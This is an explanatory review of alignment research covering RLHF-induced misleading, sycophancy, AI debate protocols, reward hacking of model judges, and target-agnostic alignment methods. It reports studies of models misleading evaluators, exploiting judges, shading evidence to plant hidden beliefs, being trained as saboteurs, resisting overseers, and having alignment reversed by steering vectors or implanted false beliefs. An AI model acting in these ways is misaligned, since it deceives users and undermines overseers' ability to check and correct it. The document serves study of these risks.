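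Training raised evaluators' approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. When the reward model had learned from judgments of the story task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

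In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories. It received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The model that answered the questions learned to sound right because it couldn't learn to answer correctly. It was given stories cut so heavily that, in more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

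Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a newer Llama model and gave both models the full text. Approval training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large improvement depended on access to the text. But accuracy in this run did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original experiment, so the change of model or other adjustments must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or the programming experiment.

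In a reply published with a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended hiding the stories from the reward model, arguing that real raters often have no time to check a long document. This is true of some raters, but it narrows the original claim to what approval training does when the judge cannot check the answer. The corrected version of the experiment shows that the same method can teach accuracy if the judge is able to check. The critics accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

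### When approval favours falsehood

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when approval training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. In their idealised version of the training, each possible answer becomes more or less common according to its reward:

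new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a user believes something false and, before approval training, the model agrees with them 20% of the time and corrects them the other 80%. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, depending on which response earns more reward.

| Reward for agreeing, compared with correcting | Agreement when β = 1 | Agreement when β = 2 |
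|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 40% | 65% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| 1 point lower | 8% | 3% |

Approval training is symmetric only in the middle row. In the other two rows it favours falsehood or truth, and stronger training increases the effect. A model that already gets the facts right almost every time has some protection. If it agreed in only one of a thousand answers before training, it would still agree less than 1% of the time in the worst case shown.

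A reward can favour correction on average and still make a model agree more often. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing and the tenth, an especially charming one, earns 4, so that agreeing answers average 0.4 points. With gentle training (β = 0.1), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 37%, because the model learns to produce the charming answers. A developer who checked only after gentle training would conclude that the training favoured the truth.

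In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that the models' behaviour changed as a result in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. Like the penalty for fabrication in the Old Bailey experiments, this penalty makes the reward depend on something besides approval.

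Sycophancy comes partly from pre-training text and example conversations, so changing approval training alone would not remove it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. When a question came with a remark such as "I think the answer is B", even models with only pre-training shifted towards B, and they shifted further if the remark came from a professor. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user objected to it without giving a reason. Every model with post-training gave in more often, including those trained on example conversations but not yet on people's preferences.

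Approval training is better described as biased than as symmetric, but the bias can go either way. It can favour the truth when raters can check an answer, as when the reward model could read the whole story, but it tends to favour falsehood when they can't, because a model can shape an invented claim to please its audience more freely than a true one. The bias towards falsehood is probably stronger when users want to hear something false, or when a developer has decided in advance on a conclusion that the facts don't support. As models take on harder work, raters will be able to check a smaller share of the answers unless they get help.

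## Debate between AI systems as a test of truth

That help could come from a second AI system with an incentive to find mistakes in the first one's work. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training models on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

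Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks as the winner whichever debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues thought that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

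"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate too early would have missed Bob's reply, so it continues until neither side can change the judge's mind. This gives debaters a reason to raise the harder arguments that Alexander feared people would never reach. The debate can still be short, because the debaters pursue one disputed point instead of listing every consideration.

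Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a simple program, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. In those debates, the program arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance. When it could switch digits during the debate, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4%, which suggests that much of the advantage for the truth came from holding that program to one claim.

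### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists judge a procedure like this by its completeness and soundness. It is complete if a debater can defend a true claim against any opponent, and sound if no debater can win with a false claim against an opponent who plays well. Both definitions usually allow a small chance of error. Neither property is enough alone, because a judge can achieve completeness by accepting every claim, or soundness by rejecting every claim. A procedure with both properties has a very high likelihood ratio, because true claims nearly always survive and false ones hardly ever do.

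Suppose Alice tells a judge that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,300, when the true total is 50,200. The judge has no time to add them up. Bob asks Alice for the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. If her answers don't add up to 50,300, the judge sees the contradiction and Alice loses. If they do, at least one must be false, because the true half-sums add up to 50,200. Bob has added up the numbers himself, so he can point to a false half, which Alice must then split into two sums of 256 numbers each. After ten halvings, she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can look up.

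The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of about a million numbers needs 20 rounds. If Alice tells the truth, all her half-sums are correct and Bob loses wherever he points, so the debate is complete. If she lies, every split leaves at least one false half-sum for Bob to follow, so the debate is sound.

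Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result about polynomial-time judges, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This is a common standard for what a computer can feasibly do. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single AI system supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check once found. A debate with enough turns lets the judge handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

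The theorem shows that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. One such problem is deciding who would win a length-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. A novice can't evaluate an expert's opening move, but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score at the end.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the sum example, assuming unlimited computing power means assuming that Bob can always tell which half is false.

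### When neither side can find the false step

Suppose instead that each of the 1,024 numbers is the result of a calculation that takes years, and that Bob found the total to be wrong by using a shortcut that reveals nothing about the parts. If one number is false, he has to guess at each step which half contains it, and his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. A false total would therefore survive his questions 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a true one, so the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate.

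Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. In a standard example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the claim is false, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. To identify a false statement, Bob would have to factor the number, a task so hard that common encryption systems rely on its difficulty. The judge could run the quick test too in this example, but many arguments have no such test.

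Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues noted in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscated arguments had arisen naturally in earlier debate experiments. One way to avoid them is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Under the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. But a model that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part works, which loses much of the efficiency of a debate that examines one disputed detail.

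#### Estimating instead of finding

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part whose probability she thinks he has put too high or too low, and breaks that part down. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she is right about the direction of the error.

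If one of 1,024 parts is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pick a true part, for which his estimate is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing. She can no longer win with an argument whose error neither of them can find.

But Bob can give the same reply when all 1,024 parts are true. He can claim that one of them is false while being almost exactly right about each, so an honest Alice earns almost nothing either. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on every part being right.

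Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. The claim would be false only if at least a quarter of those supporting studies were wrong. To deny the claim, Bob has to give at least one of those studies a 25% chance or more of being wrong. Alice can then earn a substantial reward by showing that this study is sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If the probability that each part is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε. ρ is 4 for the drug claim and 1,024 for an argument that needs all 1,024 parts to be true.

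They proved completeness, meaning that an honest Alice can expect a positive reward whatever Bob does, provided her argument is stable and she can answer every question that arises in it. They also proved soundness on average across many questions, even when Alice's argument is unstable. For any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that stops her from gaining by it and needs computing power comparable to hers. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts Alice presents at once, so she would have to split a list of 1,024 parts over several rounds.

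Bob's winning reply depends on Alice's strategy, so he may have to adapt during training as she changes it. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

#### Checking a part at random

The three researchers who found that error also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which Alice breaks her claim into parts and states which of them are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the parts, and if he is right Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a part at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that part. At the end, a person checks the one claim that remains.

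Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers in a field support a method. If most of the papers do not support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would reveal an error more than a quarter of the time. If she had claimed that only 50 papers support the method, being wrong about one could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object to such a narrow majority, and Alice then loses even if she was telling the truth.

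A single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds and ρ is the sensitivity measure used above. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, that is at least 1 in 16, so repeating the debate 50 times would catch a lie at least 96% of the time. If each round split a claim into 99 parts, a judge who checked every part after two rounds would have to examine 9,801 claims.

This guarantee applies to each question rather than to an average over many. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt his reply to Alice. He has to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which parts are false. An honest Alice still has to be able to answer every question in her argument. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can use substantially fewer checks for such arguments if it has access only to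 people's verdicts and not to how they reach them.

The new protocol does not fix the debate about the sum. Each total depends on both of its halves, so ρ is 2, and ten rounds catch a lie with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Bob could do as well by guessing, and repeating the debate until he caught the lie would take no less work than checking every number. Both new protocols guard against obfuscation by excluding true claims whose only available arguments are fragile. That is a reasonable rule for judging scientific papers, but a long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so an automatic proof checker is better suited to checking it.

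### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, but real judges make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analysed a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes makes mistakes when checking its answers. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also creates another chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. A judge who has a 95% chance of judging each step correctly will judge all ten steps of an argument correctly only about 60% of the time. Splitting an argument into small steps therefore helps only if people make far fewer mistakes on each step than on the whole argument.

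A wrong verdict does more damage in training, because the debaters learn from it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues pointed out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that training may never find a winning honest strategy even if one exists. They studied debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to work it out from the verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters could not learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters could after a fixed number of mistakes.

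They also constructed problems on which a few wrong verdicts cause many wrong answers. With a perfect judge, the debaters learn the task after only a fixed number of mistakes, say 10. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to 10 × k. These problems are deliberately difficult, so they do not predict how often ordinary training would fail.

### Experiments on factual questions

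The early experiments used questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. One- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with language models as debaters and weaker models or people as judges.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges became more accurate when the debaters, who could answer each other, were more persuasive. But more persuasive lone advisers made judges less accurate, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, because judges agreed with those advisers more often whether they were right or wrong.

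The judges in those experiments could not read the story, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on other tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate did better than consultancy, but by less than in the story experiments, and consultancy is easy to beat because it forces the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that without hidden information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge the question directly.

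#### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither model had to defend an answer it would have rejected. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

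Debate improved the judge's performance in three of the five pairs of models. On a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, the gains ranged from 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones were also the most capable.

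A single criticism produced most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. These experiments therefore support having an independent checker more than they support the long exchange of replies in the theory. Elasky and colleagues did not train the models, so rebuttals could still matter when a critic has learned to exploit the judge.

#### People with mistaken beliefs

Irving and colleagues had worried that judges might believe what they wanted to hear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either a debate or a lone adviser. Their judgements were more accurate after debate, but its advantage over the lone adviser was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

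Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each making three statements of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a lone adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

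The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its improvement may have been a return towards the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap between the groups at the end is a more cautious estimate of what debate added. People were still wrong about 40% of the time after a debate.

Carro and colleagues also used AI judges. The table shows how accurate some of them were when the researchers had not told them what to believe, with the human result for comparison.

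| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The AI judges already knew much more about the topics than people did, so most had less to gain. But the same debates that helped people and GPT-5.2 lowered Gemma's accuracy to chance. How much a debate favours the truth therefore depends heavily on who is judging it.

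When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief, debate seemed to strengthen that belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. The model may have been following its instructions rather than showing a person's reluctance to give up a conviction.

Polling several people worked better than asking one. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. In three-member panels of identical AI judges, a judge who alone had the correct answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, these figures were roughly reversed.

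### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

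Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge during training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as in the approval training Wen and colleagues studied. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. Training that rewarded correct answers directly reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

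This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections became much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Length is a symmetric tool, so it worked against correct solutions too. Kenton and colleagues thought debate training would probably go wrong this way by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room for explanations that might have helped the judge.

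They also report a less encouraging result from a similar project by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their harder problems, on which their model still had much to learn as both solver and critic.

### Truth or sincerity

Experimenters often assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. A capable model usually believes the right answer, so the debater defending it may win because it is arguing for what it believes, not because the answer is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated the effect of belief from that of truth by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, where neither side could have the facts in its favour.

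The researchers first asked four models for their views, repeating and rewording each question, and kept 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. They treated these consistent answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four were more persuasive when defending their own view.

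If the same thing happens on factual questions, debate favours whatever the debaters believe, which helps the truth only when they are right. If both have learned the same error, the debater assigned the true answer must argue against its own belief. The human advisers in Jones and colleagues' puzzle experiments showed no such handicap, so truth may have an advantage that doesn't depend on sincerity, at least for people.

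The evidence for a sincerity advantage is also weaker than it looks. When both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same answer to a given question in about 85% of the debates, regardless of which model defended it. Models trained on similar text often have similar views, so the judge may already have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models argue badly for things they don't believe.

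The models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with them. Irving and colleagues had hoped that letting debaters choose their answers would remove any need to lie. But a model may choose the answer the judge already favours to improve its chance of winning, and its opponent then has to overcome the judge's prejudice as well as the argument.

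### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A debater that wins honestly may still influence the judge's beliefs about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests the damage resulted from neglected maintenance. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge will reach the right verdict on the bridge but may blame the wrong people.

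This is a form of paltering, and an opponent rewarded only for changing the verdict has little reason to object to it. Completeness and soundness don't prevent it because they apply only to the question under debate. There are usually many ways to prove a true claim, and the debater can choose the one that best serves another purpose.

Holland and colleagues analysed a debate in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The first debater can shade every report slightly in one direction without triggering a challenge. Suppose the rules tolerate errors of up to two percentage points, and the debate has 10,000 steps, each of which should come out "yes" half the time. Reporting 51% instead of 50% at every step raises the expected number of yeses from 5,000 to 5,100. Chance typically moves the total by about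 50, so someone looking at the whole record could probably tell which way the first debater had leaned.

They proved that a debater can reveal substantial information about a second question in this way while hardly changing its chance of winning. Their result concerns how much information the record contains, not what people conclude from it, and they tested no judges. Their claim that framing true evidence can change beliefs rests on experiments by Hu and colleagues (2026), in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on direct falsehoods.

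Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent challenge a consistent lean across many rounds as well as a large error in one. Using more rounds exposes a smaller lean but gives the judge more work. Under this rule, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one that leans far enough to be detectable wins less than 1% of the time. The rule catches shaded probabilities but does not require a debater to present a balanced selection of evidence. In the bridge debate, a debater could follow the rule and still present a one-sided set of accurate reports about neglected maintenance.

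## Alignment methods that work for any target

A debater has to win over a judge who doesn't know the answer in advance, but with many alignment methods the developer decides beforehand what the model should say or refuse to say. Ball and Hackemann (2026) call these methods "purpose-agnostic tools" in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. A developer who can train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can use the same technique to make it refuse questions about a massacre. Such methods are target-agnostic, meaning they install whatever target the operator chooses.

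AI safety researcher Sarah Ball and political scientist Phil Hackemann won an award for their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an announcement from their university, LMU Munich. They worry about censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it. All alignment suppresses or alters some of a model's output, so they needed a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. This definition concerns rights and power more than truth, because a censored model may never say anything false.

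### Three stages of control

Ball and Hackemann group the methods by when a developer applies them, and compare what each requires.

| Stage | Access needed | Computing cost | Ease of changing the target | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The whole pre-training process | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
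| Inference-time control | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

Data filtering determines which text a model learns from. Developers remove duplicates, personal details and unsafe or poor-quality pages. They use rules, such as lists of blocked websites and forbidden words, or classifiers, which are models that recognise unwanted text. The company that builds the base model chooses what to remove, though a government can dictate the choice by law. Changing that choice later means training again from scratch, which few organisations can afford. Filtering has a strong effect because a model can't repeat information it has never seen unless someone supplies it in later training or in a prompt.

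In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate "core socialist values". The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training models. Filtering and censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training.

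In post-training, a company that trains a model on human approval can select sympathetic raters and tell them which answers to prefer. If it uses written guidelines instead, it needs no raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Rewriting the list is easier than collecting thousands of new human judgments. Post-training has shallower effects than pre-training, and further training can undo them, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o's refusals.

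China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Inference-time control steers a trained model while people are using it, through a system prompt or a classifier that blocks certain questions or answers. It is cheap and the operator can change it in minutes, but it leaves the model's knowledge and tendencies the same. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had blocked the completed text.

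Ball and Hackemann took these cases from press reports and other people's research, and ran no experiments. The cases are good evidence that developers use alignment methods for political ends, but they don't show that the methods are symmetric, because nobody compared how much effort it takes to install opposite targets or how well each one persists.

### Installing opposite characters

*Open Character Training* comes closer to that comparison. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used one training method to give three small open models eleven different characters. The "flourishing" character puts human flourishing above everything else, while the "misaligned" one is a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice.

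For each character, the researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained the small model towards those answers and away from its usual ones. The small model then wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these too. To measure the result, they had each model choose one trait from a pair, such as pedantic and supportive, and recorded which one it displayed.

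The training method worked for both good and bad characters. Training for the flourishing character suppressed traits such as arrogance, and training for the misaligned one shifted preferences in roughly the opposite direction. Training had little or no effect on scores on common ability tests. It also removed most of the differences between the three models. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards.

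Other work suggests that some targets take hold better than others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a small model on four rival constitutions. Three came from moral philosophy: judging acts by their consequences, following universal duties, and cultivating virtues. The fourth told the model to be subordinate to humans and let them set its goals. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests.

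All four constitutions made the model much safer, even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. In the worst of these narrow cases, the rate of harmful answers still fell by about 56 percentage points. The models also adopted the views they were taught. For example, the one trained to focus on consequences became more willing to break a moral rule to prevent harm. The models learned the subordinate character least well, partly because one version hedged so much that it seldom clearly agreed with anything.

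Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that a target is easier to train into a model if the pre-training text contains many coherent examples of it. If so, training favours characters that are common in human writing. Both virtuous people and villains are common there, which may be why the saboteur was no harder to create.

Obedience is an unusual target because it leaves later choices to whoever gives the orders. In Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn's *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), models trained to be subordinate were the least inclined to resist human control or seek power, but also the easiest for users to misuse. Models trained to be virtuous resisted misuse well but were more inclined to resist human overseers too. Training a model to obey therefore makes the model itself a more symmetric tool, since it will serve honest and dishonest users in much the same way.

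### The alignment paradox

If a method can install opposite targets, someone may also be able to reverse a target after training. West and Aydin's *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) makes the stronger claim that better alignment may make a model easier to misalign. To behave well reliably, a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Once it represents that distinction cleanly, someone can reverse it without damaging the model's other abilities.

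As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called its internal state. Researchers can compare the average state when a model gives one kind of answer with the average when it gives another. The difference is a steering vector, and adding it changes what the model writes next:

new internal state = old internal state + steering vector

West and Aydin use the example of a question about Vladimir Putin. Adding a suitable vector turns a neutral answer into a favourable one, and subtracting the same vector makes the answer unfavourable.

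A simplified example shows why clean separation might matter. Suppose a single number in the internal state determines whether an answer is honest, with positive values giving honest answers. In a well-aligned model, the number averages +2 for honest answers and −2 for dishonest ones, and typically varies by 0.5 around each average. Subtracting 4, the difference between the averages, turns almost every honest answer into a dishonest one. In a poorly aligned model, the averages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the number typically varies by 2. Subtracting the difference, now 1, raises the share of dishonest answers in the originally honest group only from about 40% to 60%. A larger shift would make more of these answers dishonest, but might also garble the model's writing.

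West and Aydin think that misleading prompts and separate programs that rewrite a model's answers could exploit the same distinction. Their opinion column reports no new experiment. They cite studies in which steering changed models' flattery, invention of facts and willingness to accept correction. Those studies show that steering works, but not that it works better on better-aligned models. To test the paradox, researchers would have to align copies of one model to different degrees and measure how easily each copy's alignment can be reversed.

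Later experiments support part of the argument. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model to give risky financial advice, then extracted an honesty vector from the original model and added it to the corrupted one. The corrupted model's score on an honesty test rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, higher than before the bad training, and its rate of misaligned answers on other questions fell from 41% to between 21% and 24%. The honesty direction still worked after the bad training, so it could be used to help repair a bad model as well as to subvert a good one.

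Other findings make a simple switch between good and bad less plausible. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some internal directions that track truth across many subjects and others that track it in only one. The specialised directions were better for steering. Post-training also moved flattering lies further from other kinds of falsehood, so it doesn't just separate true from false more clearly. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that adding some vectors weakens the behaviour they were supposed to strengthen. The researchers could often work out when to flip the sign, so this complicates steering but doesn't prevent it.

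There is good evidence that people with access to a model's internal state can push it in either direction. The claim that gives the paradox its name, that alignment itself makes this easier, is still a reasonable hypothesis.

### Falsehoods that contradict what a model knows

The methods would not be fully symmetric if true beliefs were easier to install than false ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply they could implant 24 false claims in a large Llama model. In this research, "belief" means that a model acts as if a claim were true. The researchers tried prompt instructions, direct edits to the model's weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the claim as fact.

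The tests checked whether the model used the false claim in related tasks and maintained it when challenged. For example, a model that has adopted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes oven software. Prompts made the model use the false claims, but it often abandoned them when challenged. Direct edits mostly failed. The invented documents worked much better, but the result depended on how plausible the claim was.

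| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the belief withstand challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly |
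| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often not |

The researchers warned the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns. The first model usually kept the more plausible beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. A smaller reasoning model hardly ever gave up its false beliefs when it had more time to reason. By contrast, the model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

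Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple detector on a model's internal state to separate true statements from false ones, including claims they had implanted. It caught the subtle and the blatant falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

This is a real but limited advantage for truth. A false claim about gravity conflicts with thousands of other things the model has learned, whereas a false claim about one golfer's decision conflicts with very few. The resistance comes from the model's other knowledge, so it would presumably also work against a true claim that contradicted a widespread error. It gives little protection against invented news, which is what a propagandist is most likely to want. A government that controlled the pre-training data could weaken the resistance further by removing the text that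 a falsehood contradicts. That would be expensive, and Slocum and colleagues did not test it.

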